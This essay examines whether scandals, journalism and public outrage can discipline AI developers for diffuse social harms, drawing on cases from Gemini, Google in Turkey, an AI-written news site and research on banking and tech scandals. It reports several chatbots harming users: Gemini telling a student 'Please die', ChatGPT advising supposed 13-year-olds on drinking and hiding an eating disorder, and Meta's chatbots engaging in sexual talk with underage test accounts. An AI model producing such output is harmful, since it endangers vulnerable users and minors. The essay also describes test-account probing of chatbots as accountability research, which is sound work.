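# Can Scandals Hold AI Developers Accountable for Diffuse Harms to Society?

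## What scandals, accountability and diffuse harms are

Corporate scandals have driven customers away, ended executives' careers and led legislatures to pass new laws. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have had scandals too. But many of the harms people fear from AI would build up slowly, across millions of people and from several causes at once. It is uncertain whether a scandal can make a developer answer for such harms.

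Two AI incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difficulty. An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system led, or nearly led, to harm. Both incidents involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents and securities filings, compares them.

In the first, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot, Gemini, for homework on the problems of ageing adults. Gemini produced a message that called him a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please." His sister, who was sitting next to him, told reporters that the same words could push someone who was alone and thinking of self-harm over the edge, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Google replied that the message had violated its policies and that it had taken action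 to prevent similar ones. But Reddy wanted such tools "held responsible", according to the headline of CBS News Detroit's *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*.

The second incident took place in Turkey, where independent news sites lost much of their traffic from Google. Bahadır Özgür, a journalist at the news site Gazete Duvar, wrote on X that changes to Google's algorithms had cut online outlets' traffic by 60 to 80 percent, and their revenue by about as much. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Google accused of censoring independent media outlets in Turkey* includes his post and similar complaints from editors. An editor at the daily Birgün said that independent outlets had become barely visible on Google News and on Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles.

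Those figures are the outlets' own, and Google rejected the accusation behind them. In March 2025 a spokesperson said the company's changes did not target individual websites and were meant to improve search overall, according to Arab News' *Turkiye's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes*. Gazete Duvar closed that week, blaming inflation as well as Google. The cause was still in dispute a year later, when the International Press Institute's *Letter to Google urging action on algorithmic impact on independent media* put the losses in the same range and traced them to a series of updates between August 2024 and March 2025. The institute also asked Google for the raw traffic and ranking data that would show whether independent outlets had fared worse than pro-government ones.

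The Gemini message falls under concentrated harm, meaning serious harm to identifiable people or organisations that arises from an event. The worst outcome Reddy's sister described did not happen, but anyone could see who had received the message, when, and from which product. Diffuse harm consists of many small or slow losses across a population, with several contributing causes. The Turkish case involved both kinds. The harm to the outlets was fairly concentrated, because they were identifiable and lost a great deal. The diffuse harm fell on readers, who could not identify the articles that failed to appear on their phones. In Duvar English's *An open letter to protest Google's 'destructive' algorithm for independent news outlets*, the outlets complained that the changes also made it harder for the public to reach news. Reporters Without Borders estimates that the government influences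 about 90 percent of the country's media.

### Scandal

A scandal is the public revelation of a transgression, followed by sustained publicity and condemnation. This definition draws on *Political Scandal* (2000) by the sociologist John Thompson. In Thompson's account, a scandal involves a breach of some value, norm or moral code, and an element of secrecy. Outsiders learn of the breach or strongly believe it happened, some of them disapprove, and some say so publicly. The people responsible may lose their reputation. Thompson adds that scandals involve a middle range of wrongdoing, more serious than a parking violation but far less serious than genocide.

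A scandal needs lasting publicity to have political effects. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, political scientists who wrote the book *Billionaire Backlash* about corporate scandals, explained why in the interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026). According to Lee, sustained coverage turns a revelation into common knowledge, meaning that people know about the wrongdoing and know that others know too. It also reduces a complicated subject to a simple question that people can be angry about.

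The amount of scandal, however, is a poor measure of the amount of wrongdoing. In *On Scandal*, Adut defines scandal as "the disruptive publicity of transgression" and finds no direct relationship between breaking rules and causing a scandal. Many people in London knew of Oscar Wilde's relationships with men while he was the star of its literary scene, but only the public trials of 1895 ruined him. French politicians relied on illegal funds for most of the twentieth century, and hardly anyone objected until the late 1980s. In the 1990s, legal officials placed at least nine hundred elected politicians under examination for corruption. If Adut is right, a company's harms may be large and widely known for years without causing a scandal.

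The two Alphabet incidents also differ on this point. Google conceded that the Gemini message broke its own policies, so nobody had to argue that something had gone wrong. In Turkey, journalists published plenty of condemnation, but Google denied any transgression.

### Accountability and discipline

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, sets out the standard account, which he developed for European Union institutions. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For Bovens, a sanction must be possible, but the forum need not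 use it. Exposure alone therefore does not make a company accountable, and neither does openness, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) apply this scheme to AI, asking who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They also repeat a 1996 warning by one of them, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, that software makers can escape responsibility by treating errors as unavoidable. Google partly did this in its statement about Gemini when it said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, sometimes give "non-sensical responses". But it also admitted a breach and promised a remedy. Bovens would count bad publicity as an informal consequence, so this was a weak form of accountability. It was weak because CBS News could ask for an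 explanation and broadcast it, but could not check the remedy or require a better one.

A regulator can do more. In March 2025 the Turkish outlets said they would go to the country's Competition Authority, and in November 2026 the authority announced an investigation of Google. The investigation concerns AI Overviews and AI Mode, newer products that answer users' questions with AI-generated text, rather than the earlier ranking changes. If the authority finds an infringement, it can fine Google and order it to stop, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google's AI-generated summaries*. Under interim measures the authority has already ordered, Google must let news publishers decide whether its AI features may use their content, and the choice must not affect their visibility elsewhere on Google. The announcement gives no deadline or technical method, as Rijo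 (2026) points out in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*. This forum has real power over Google, but it is a competition authority, and the protections it has ordered are for publishers, so readers stand to gain only indirectly.

A firm that has answered for its conduct and been punished may still go on as before. Discipline is a lasting change in how a firm or its competitors behave, made because they expect consequences. Punishing one firm does not necessarily deter the rest of its industry. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), a study of workplace safety, calls the effect on the firm that receives the bad publicity "specific deterrence" and the effect on others that want to avoid the same treatment "general deterrence".

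General deterrence can be strong. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about facilities that had broken its rules. It used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. Whether a case fell just above or just below the cutoff was close to random, so Johnson (2020) could compare what happened around the two groups. Other facilities improved their compliance and had fewer injuries after a release. The regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Violations at other companies within about three miles fell by 73 percent, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, but companies made changes only where they faced a threat of union action.

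That condition limits how far the result applies to AI. The regulator had written safety rules to enforce, inspectors had established the violations that were publicized, and the people at risk were employees who could put pressure on the firms. People who suffer a diffuse harm from AI may have no rule to cite and no way to put pressure on the developer.

### Five features of diffuse harm

Diffuse harms differ from one another, and few have every one of these features to the full:

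- No single event marks the harm. A threatening message has a date and a transcript, while a gradual change in what people read has neither.
- Each person loses little, often too little to notice and nearly always too little to justify a lawsuit.
- Many parties contribute to it. Cooper and colleagues use Nissenbaum's phrase "many hands" for the trouble this causes when someone tries to assign responsibility.
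- It comes on slowly, so that each month looks much like the month before.
- Often nobody has broken a rule. Data protection law generally reaches companies only when they break a promise in a privacy policy or neglect a set procedure, Cofone, in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, argues, while the deeper harms come from what AI systems infer about people and how others later use those inferences.

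The third feature makes it hard to attribute harms, that is, to show that a particular actor's conduct caused a particular harm. Gazete Duvar's closure had at least two possible causes, even though it was a single business with its own accounts. Harm to a whole reading public would have many more.

Lawful conduct can still cause a scandal, since Thompson counts breaches of values and moral codes as transgressions. But somebody must first persuade people that the conduct was wrong, and a company that has followed every rule can cite that in its defence. Cofone wants a standard for AI comparable to negligence law, which can hold a driver liable for an accident even if the driver obeyed every traffic regulation.

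Three feared effects of AI fit the description. Employers may give AI the tasks they once gave to junior staff, so that people looking for a first job find fewer openings and cannot tell why. AI summaries may satisfy readers who would otherwise visit a news site, until fewer organisations can afford to report the news on which the summaries depend. Students may learn less if a chatbot does the exercises that would have taught them. The size of each effect and AI's part in causing it are disputed. For news, Hürriyet Daily News cites a Reuters Institute report in which media executives expected traffic from search engines to fall by 43 percent over three years. The executives have a stake in the matter, and their forecast covers visits to websites, not how well informed the public will be.

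### From exposure to changed conduct

Four things have to happen in turn if a scandal is to discipline a developer.

The first is exposure. A journalist, researcher or victim may reveal hidden conduct, or an employee may do so through a whistleblower channel, a protected way for insiders to report wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the firm.

Exposure then has to create public demand for a response. Lee describes scandals as mobilising latent opinion, meaning views that the public holds but does not act on until an event brings them out. Many people may already have a general distrust of AI companies that does not affect how they vote or what they buy.

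The next step is a sanction, from markets or from the law. In markets, customers, suppliers, workers or investors impose a reputational penalty by offering a firm worse terms. The penalty is the value the firm loses as a result, not counting legal costs. Third parties, meaning people harmed by a firm they don't deal with, can't impose this penalty and must rely on courts, regulators or legislators. The law may also punish a firm or its leaders for unrelated misconduct, meaning wrongdoing other than the harm that critics mainly care about. Even a severe penalty of this kind can leave the firm with no reason to reduce that harm.

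The last link is a change in conduct by the firm concerned and preferably by its competitors. For diffuse harm, success means that developers reduce the harm itself and keep it down after the publicity has passed. A company can correct the thing that embarrassed it and leave the larger problem alone. Google said it had acted against messages like the one Reddy received. If the fix worked, users are safer from threats, but any slow effect of chatbots on how students learn is unchanged. In Turkey, Google could comply fully with the order on AI Overviews, and publishers could gain from it, without readers finding any more independent news than they do now.

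## What investigative and undercover journalism can expose

Reporting exposes hidden conduct in stages. Somebody, often an insider, gives a journalist a tip. The journalist then needs access, perhaps through public records or a job on the premises, to get documents or recordings that will hold up if the company denies the story. Before publishing, reporters usually ask the company for comment, which can itself prompt changes. After Reuters asked Meta about passages that let its chatbots flirt with children, Meta deleted them. Once the story is out, officials may follow up using powers that journalists lack, such as the power to demand evidence.

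An investigation in April 2026 followed some of these stages. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comment for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The questions were loaded, and Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston could investigate without an insider because the site's operators had left the code for their editorial tools in a file that every visitor's browser downloads. Johnston (2026) reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the code included instructions for an "AI interviewer" and a button for generating a draft. The site had published 94 articles in under four months. An AI-text detector classed 69 percent of them as fully AI-written and another 28 percent as partly AI-written.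 The operators had published 42 articles that the site's own automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

The code could not show who was paying, so Johnston inferred it from a chain of connections. One of the few people to share the articles on X ran a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, which listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its main funders. Johnston's headline said that the super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, although one passage of the article said only that this would follow if the inference was right. Leading the Future then confirmed part of the link. In a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, it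 said that a vendor had apparently used the site without the super PAC's knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor.

The site published nothing more after the story, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), though it had never had many readers. On 1 June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) declared that no outside political group spoke for the company and criticised astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support. OpenAI employees had pressed for a clarification at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. They had wider complaints about the super PAC, so the news site was at most one reason for the statement. Days after the statement, the super PAC's sister organisation, Build American AI, admitted that one of its vendors had been running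 anonymous accounts on X.

Officials were in a poor position to do more. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported in May 2026 that the Federal Election Commission had gone more than a year without the four commissioners it needs to open formal investigations or impose penalties. In October, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) described other sites, of unknown origin, that targeted important congressional races. Johnston's story appears to have ended one operation and embarrassed the people around it, but the practice continued.

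### What happens when a newspaper closes

Places that lost their newspaper provide better evidence of whether the press restrains companies in general, which a single case can't show. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 facilities, such as factories and shops, owned by publicly traded companies. Between 2003 and 2015, 33 daily newspapers closed in the areas they studied. Those papers had covered 49 counties containing 1,357 of the facilities.

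The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. For each facility that lost its local paper, they measured how violations and penalties changed between the three years before the closure and the three years after. They then subtracted the change at facilities in places where no paper had closed. This removes increases that happened everywhere, such as when a regulator hires more inspectors and finds more violations. Relative to the comparison facilities, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. The larger rise in penalties suggests that violations increased more in severity than in number.

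Three findings suggest that newspaper closures themselves increased misconduct, rather than a declining local economy that both closed the newspaper and led factories to cut corners. Heese and colleagues found the effect mainly at large or heavily covered companies, which the press had presumably watched most closely, whereas a local slump should have affected their less prominent neighbours too. They also found it mainly in counties that had only one paper. Finally, they used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers without giving factories any new reason to break rules. Misconduct rose after closures that Craigslist had made more likely.

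The study counts only violations that agencies detected and punished, so its estimates are probably too low. Newspapers can help agencies find violations, so a closure may hide some misconduct while encouraging more. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Jonas Heese on the Effects of Local Newspaper Closures on Corporate Misconduct*, Heese mentioned a measure that does not depend on inspectors. Toxic emissions, which factories report themselves, rose by about 18 percent in areas where papers closed. Higher emissions aren't necessarily illegal, but the rise suggests that factories changed their behavior and that regulators did not simply become stricter.

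The implications for AI are less clear. Well over half of the violations concerned workplace safety, and all of them broke existing rules. Local papers also benefited from being close to the companies they covered. The Rocky Mountain News in Denver, which closed in 2009, broke the story of fraud at Denver-based Qwest a year before the Securities and Exchange Commission acted. A reporter who lives near an AI developer's offices may hear from its staff, but the people its products affect live all over the world.

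### Going undercover

Documents can reveal a company's policy, but executives can dispute what it meant in practice. Hidden-camera footage can show what people did, and sometimes what they intended. In 2018, for example, Channel 4 News secretly filmed executives of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica explaining how they could entrap politicians. Reporters have to deceive people to get such footage, and viewers have to trust an editor's selection from hours of tape.

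The supermarket chain Food Lion exploited both weaknesses against the American television network ABC. In 1992 two ABC producers used false identities and references to get jobs at Food Lion, where they recorded about 45 hours of tape with concealed cameras. The broadcast used a small part of it, which appeared to show staff grinding out-of-date beef with fresh beef and putting new dates on old fish. Food Lion accused ABC of staging scenes and editing selectively. It sued over how the producers had obtained the footage rather than for libel, because a libel suit would have required it to prove that ABC had knowingly or recklessly broadcast falsehoods.

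In 1997 a jury awarded Food Lion more than $5.5 million in punitive damages against ABC, which the trial judge cut to $315,000. Two years later, in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC*, a federal appeals court threw out the fraud finding and the punitive damages. Food Lion was left with $2, one dollar for trespass and one for the ABC producers' disloyalty to Food Lion as their employer. The court also refused to make ABC pay for business that Food Lion lost because of the broadcast. ABC won financially, but the ruling came almost seven years after the programme, and a small newsroom might not have been able to keep going that long.

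Several farming states went further and made undercover methods a crime, under what critics call "ag-gag" laws. Idaho passed one in 2014, after an animal rights group released a video of workers beating cows at a dairy. Anyone who secretly filmed inside a farm could face up to a year in jail. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), a federal appeals court struck down the bans on filming and on lying to get in, but upheld a ban on lying to get a job with the intention of harming the business. In 2021, another appeals court upheld Iowa's ban on entering a farm under false pretences. The same undercover method may therefore be legal in some states and illegal in others.

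These laws imply that farm owners feared the videos, but the measured effect on demand is modest. In *Impacts of Animal Well-Being and Welfare Media on Meat Demand* (2011), the economists Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk compared American meat purchases with the amount of press coverage of animal welfare. Demand for pork and poultry was slightly lower when there was more coverage, but they found no such effect for beef. Consumers shifted their spending to non-meat foods rather than to other meats. The study includes all press coverage of animal welfare, so it can't isolate the effect of undercover footage.

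Videos have had clearer effects on regulators. In January 2008 the Humane Society of the United States released undercover footage of workers at Hallmark/Westland, a Californian slaughterhouse, using forklifts and electric prods on cows too sick to stand. Government inspectors had been working at the plant while this happened. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, then the largest meat recall in American history, and in 2009 the Department of Agriculture closed a loophole that had let some such cows into the food supply. Although the investigator had filmed cruelty, the recall was about food safety, because the plant had failed to have inspectors re-examine animals that collapsed after passing their first inspection.

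### The Jungle and its readers

The same thing had happened a century earlier. In 1904 the socialist writer Upton Sinclair spent seven weeks among Chicago's meatpacking workers, walking through the plants in shabby clothes with a lunch pail to pass as one of them. In his novel *The Jungle*, published as a book in 1906, low pay, injury and debt gradually ruin a Lithuanian immigrant. Sinclair wanted readers to side with the workers, but many were more troubled by the passages about what went into the sausages.

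President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago, and they confirmed much of what Sinclair had written about the filth. On 30 June 1906 Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act, which put federal inspectors in the plants, and the Pure Food and Drug Act, which banned adulterated and mislabelled products from interstate trade. Neither law dealt with wages or industrial accidents. Sinclair complained that he had aimed at the public's heart "and by accident I hit it in the stomach". Congress did not pass a general workplace safety law until 1970.

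The book was only one cause. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, had campaigned for a food law for two decades, and the Senate passed a bill the month the book came out. Legislators already had a remedy ready when the scandal broke, but they don't have one for most of the harms that people fear from AI.

Exposure can also work against diffuse harm. Tainted meat was a fairly diffuse harm, since it put millions of people at a small risk and hardly anyone who fell ill could have traced the cause to a particular packer. The workers' injuries were much more concentrated, yet the law did not address them. Exposing the meat seems to have worked because readers ate it themselves and an inspector could walk into a plant and see what was wrong. Some diffuse harms from AI might meet both conditions. If a developer had secretly told its chatbot to favour advertisers in its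 answers, every user could feel cheated, and a leaked instruction would prove it. A gradual loss of entry-level jobs would meet neither condition, because most newspaper readers already have a job or have retired, and a reporter could not film the loss happening in any one place.

### Effects that no camera can record

A camera records what particular people do, so it would not show whether chatbots cause students to learn less. That effect would be the difference between what students know and what they would have known without chatbots. Footage of any one student would just show someone doing homework. Even a large effect might appear only in data on thousands of students.

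Test accounts fill part of this gap. An investigator poses as a certain kind of user, sends many messages and records how the product responds. The Associated Press's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes a watchdog group's test in which ChatGPT told supposed 13-year-olds how to get drunk and hide an eating disorder. The Wall Street Journal used accounts labelled as underage to draw Meta's chatbots into sexual conversations, according to Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations*. Other people can repeat such tests, unlike a secretly filmed conversation.

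Companies use the method too. In 2026 WIRED revealed that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as minors to test ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. One round, which ended in August 2025, included more than 45,000 prompts, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026). One contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old and asked where to buy pills. Meta called the work standard practice for making chatbots safe. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the prompts and said that a long project with fake children's accounts fell outside what the industry usually means by standard practice.

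The story led to company statements but no sanctions. Character.AI said the testing had broken its terms of service, OpenAI said it was looking into the matter, and Google said it had not approved the tests and that Gemini had responded in line with its policies. The Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, months before the story. WIRED had exposed a deception that involved a code name and a contractor and was documented in spreadsheets. The more important question for parents is how often these chatbots give dangerous answers to children in distress. Meta had collected a great deal of evidence on that, but the argument after publication was mostly about whether it should have.

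Independent testers break the same kinds of rules. Robbie Torney, an officer of the child safety group Common Sense Media, told the Senate that the group's assessments technically violate the terms of nearly every major platform it examines (Torney, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*). A company could close the group's accounts halfway through a test. Torney also listed what testers can't learn from outside, such as how often filters miss dangerous material and how many young users heed a warning. Testers can use an account to show that a chatbot will give a certain answer, but only the company knows how many real teenagers have received it.

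Data journalism instead collects many records that look harmless individually. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), the investigative group Bellingcat compared more than 300 online video campaigns from the 2026 midterm elections. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters in either state would have seen ordinary campaigning, and only someone who compared the advertisements could see that the same industry had funded both.

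Bellingcat could make that comparison because Google keeps a public archive of the political advertisements it carries. AI developers hold the corresponding records for chatbots, and Torney said that they often give testers nothing beyond what is already public. Even complete records would only show what the chatbots wrote. To find out whether students learned less as a result, researchers would also need a comparison group of similar students who had not used chatbots, just as Heese and colleagues needed towns that had kept their newspapers.

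## When exposure creates public demand for regulation

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Lee make the strongest case for relying on scandals. They argue that corporate scandals can turn readers into a political force, even though most people who read about a company's wrongdoing never do anything about it. In their view, large companies usually get the rules they want because their lobbyists follow every amendment and voters do not. A scandal disrupts this by making millions of people angry about the same simple story at once. Politicians can usually tell from polls what voters want, so an outburst of latent opinion that polls had missed unnerves them, and siding with the company becomes embarrassing.

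Public anger does not produce laws by itself, however. Culpepper and Lee say that a scandal opens a window of opportunity that someone then has to use, an idea they take from the political scientist John Kingdon. They call this person a policy entrepreneur, usually someone who has promoted the same solution for years while few people paid attention. Some policy entrepreneurs hold office, while others are outsiders like Max Schrems. Lee recounts in Simon's *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy* that Schrems, an Austrian, was a visiting law student in California when he heard a Facebook lawyer speak and realised how much the company knew about its users. The California Review of Books' review *Billionaire Backlash* lists what Culpepper and Lee think a scandal needs: anger, information clear enough for people to see that a company is hurting someone, and some latent public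 opinion to build on.

### What the experiments measured

The best evidence that scandals change public opinion comes from survey experiments. For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2020. About 17,500 of them took part in the first experiment, in which each person read one randomly chosen article. Some articles described a scandal at a real bank, such as Wells Fargo in the United States or Deutsche Bank in Germany, in language taken from news reports. The control group read about the ordinary business of a company such as Office Depot. Everyone then responded to six statements, including one that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with 5 indicating the strongest support for regulating banks.

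They wrote the scandal article in five versions:

| Version | What it added to the basic story | Rise in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scandal | Nothing | 0.10 |
| Left-wing party | Comments from a party of the left | 0.10 |
| Right-wing party | Comments from a party of the right | 0.13 |
| Capture | Close ties between banks and the officials who regulate them | 0.12 |
| Victim | The experience of one victim | 0.11 |

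A tenth of a point is a small change, but it came from a single article. For comparison, people who trusted banks one point less on a nine-point scale scored 0.16 points higher on support for regulation. An upbeat article about a bank and its chief executive had no significant effect.

The differences between the five versions were small enough to be due to chance. Lee, a former political organiser, told Grossmann he had expected stories about victims to work much better than a plain account of what the company did. If campaigners do not need a victim's story, that helps with diffuse harm, which rarely provides one. But every version described misconduct at a named bank, so the experiment did not test how people respond when there is neither a victim's story nor an obvious culprit.

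The researchers repeated the test later in 2020 with different banks and scandals, and the average effect fell to 0.06. Scandal articles had a significant effect in both rounds only in Australia and France, and they had no significant effect in either round in Switzerland. Culpepper and colleagues suggest that the Swiss trust their banks more, so there was less latent anger to activate. That may be right, but Switzerland still reformed its banks. CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, the project's report to its European funder, names the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland as the countries with the most significant banking reforms. A country can evidently reform its banks without the kind of shift in opinion that these experiments detect.

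The results for technology companies were stronger. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some read about Cambridge Analytica, which had used a Facebook app to get private information on as many as 87 million users and could use it to target political messages. Support for regulating technology companies rose in all four countries, by 0.10 points in the United Kingdom and 0.32 in the United States. The researchers had expected no effect in the United States because the big technology companies are based there.

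People on the left and the right responded about equally. Among centrists and conservatives who read the article, strong support for regulation rose from 36 percent before the experiment to 50 percent after it, and among progressives it rose from 53 to 63 percent. Readers also said the issue mattered more to them personally, which is important because politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't affect how people vote.

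Anger seems to be part of the explanation. Readers of the scandal article were angrier than the control group, and angrier readers wanted more regulation. CORDIS reports the same pattern for bank scandals. Anger's role is less certain than the effect of the articles, because the researchers could assign articles at random but could not assign anger. In both studies, people also gave their opinions right after reading an article a researcher had given them, which many would have skipped in ordinary life.

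### Scandals that led to new laws

The financial crisis of 2008 did enormous damage but did not guarantee a strong law. In April 2010, the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of American finance, was stuck in the Senate. Republicans were trying to get it weakened by using the filibuster, which can delay a vote indefinitely. Carl Levin, a Democratic senator whose subcommittee could demand documents, had obtained about two million emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Culpepper told Grossmann that Goldman had assumed nobody would read them all. Levin's staff read them all and found employees mocking investments that the bank was selling to its clients.

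On 27 April Levin questioned Goldman executives for 11 hours. He asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, whether he felt anything when he read that employees had called one investment a "shitty deal". Viniar replied, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email." The filibuster collapsed almost immediately and Dodd-Frank became law within three months, according to *A right good scandal* (2026), Prospect's review of the book. Republicans disliked the bill as much as before, but they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

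A column written the day before the hearing supports part of this account. The Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Goldman had provoked a fierce reaction at first, but Bing (2010), in *The lesson of Goldman Sachs*, thought the outrage had since cooled and credited Goldman's spending on public relations. If he was right, Levin revived fading anger. However, the case and the hearing came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the Republicans' retreat.

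The hearings also tied a complicated crisis to identifiable people. The crisis had many causes and millions of victims, which makes it a better model for diffuse harm from AI than most corporate scandals. In *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, Culpepper and Lee report a 2016 experiment in which people who read an article focused on Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, became more favourable to regulation and blamed banks more for the crisis than a control group did. Levin's hearing was about how one bank had treated its clients, but the law that followed covered the whole industry.

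The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets rules for how organisations handle personal data, had a similar history. On 2 June 2013 Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was guiding the bill through the European Parliament, complained that it had drawn more than 3,000 amendments and that 80 percent of them originated outside the EU, mainly with Silicon Valley companies. Four days later, newspapers published the first documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which revealed that the US National Security Agency had been accessing ordinary people's data with the help of big technology firms. Viviane Reding, the commissioner who had proposed the GDPR, promoted it as Europe's answer to the revelations. When Parliament voted the following March, only ten members opposed it, as Prospect recounts.

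The same revelations did not lead to a privacy law in the United States. Culpepper attributes this to timing and institutions. The Obama administration was responsible for the agency that had done the spying, and it had no bill ready. By the time it produced one, officials had consulted technology companies so closely that privacy advocates no longer wanted it. In Europe, the bill was already in Parliament when the public became angry.

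However, the GDPR protected Europeans against the routine collection of personal data by companies, because that was what the pending bill dealt with. This harm is related to the government spying that Snowden had exposed, but more diffuse. The GDPR gave no remedy for the spying itself, because national security lies outside its scope.

In California, the policy entrepreneur was Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer who was collecting signatures to put a privacy law to a public vote. When the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018, state legislators concluded that his measure would pass. They passed a privacy law themselves because they could amend it later, and companies immediately began trying to weaken it. In 2020, Mactaggart put a measure of more than 50 pages to voters that allowed legislators to strengthen the law but not weaken it. About 56 percent voted for it. At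 the federal level, by contrast, the scandal led to a $5 billion penalty for Facebook but no general privacy law.

Technology companies then turned to other states. Culpepper told Grossmann that Amazon wrote a weaker bill for Virginia, and that a legislator there copied it and got it passed. About 20 states now have privacy laws, and California's is by far the strictest. Culpepper thinks the companies want to stop California's version from becoming the national standard. Mactaggart had found a way to protect a law from the legislature that passed it, but it had no force outside California.

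### FTX and the two stories about it

Culpepper and Lee also study scandals that changed little, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been diverting customers' money to his own trading firm. Few Americans had firm views about cryptocurrency, and over 70 percent told the researchers they did not know much about it. Republicans and Democrats also agreed about the culprit. In a poll soon afterwards, 71 percent of Republicans and 70 percent of Democrats said he should be convicted. According to the theory, a scandal like this should have produced broad demand for regulation.

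Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, in *Media effects revisited*, had already surveyed a panel of Americans about politics and regulation and were waiting for a large scandal when FTX collapsed. They questioned 2,036 of these people within a month of the collapse and 1,679 of them again in March 2023. About two thirds could pick FTX out of a list as a recent news event. On average, they supported cryptocurrency regulation slightly more than people who had missed the story, by 0.08 points on a five-point scale, but the difference varied by party. Democrats who knew about FTX supported regulation 0.19 points more than Democrats who did not, while Republicans who knew about it supported regulation 0.21 points less than Republicans who did not.

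The researchers also ran an experiment with 968 other Americans and found an effect in the opposite direction. Reading an article about FTX raised Republicans' support for regulation by 0.23 points but did not change Democrats' views.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of Republicans had heard different accounts of the scandal. People in the panel had followed it through news sources they chose. Fox News and the Wall Street Journal wrote mostly about Bankman-Fried's morals and his large donations to Democrats, while the New York Times and MSNBC paid more attention to the lack of regulation. When asked what caused the collapse, 41 percent of Republicans in the panel chose the moral failings of individuals and 14 percent chose weak regulation, compared with 18 and 31 percent of Democrats. In the experiment, everyone read the same article, which carried no newspaper's name and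 covered both the fraud and the unclear rules that had made fraud easier. Democrats' views may have stayed the same because they already scored 4.18 out of 5 before reading it.

Differences among right-wing panel members also fit this explanation. Of those who had learned about FTX from a left-leaning source, 26 percent blamed weak regulation, compared with 12 percent of those who had relied on right-leaning sources. The groups were small, and conservatives who read the New York Times probably differ from other conservatives in other ways. Still, the researchers found little sign that Republicans were unwilling to consider regulation; most had heard accounts of the scandal that treated regulation as irrelevant.

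Bankman-Fried received a 25-year sentence under existing fraud laws, but no rush to regulate cryptocurrency followed, and little changed for the industry. If the public blamed a scandal at an AI developer on one bad executive, the developer's rivals might similarly hope to avoid new regulation.

### Exxon Knew

In 2015 the news site Inside Climate News reported that Exxon scientists had accurately modelled global warming as early as the late 1970s. Managers knew of the work, yet for decades the company publicly stressed how uncertain climate science was. Campaigners called the scandal "Exxon Knew". Culpepper and Lee, quoted in Prospect, concluded that the scandal had no visible effect on American climate policy.

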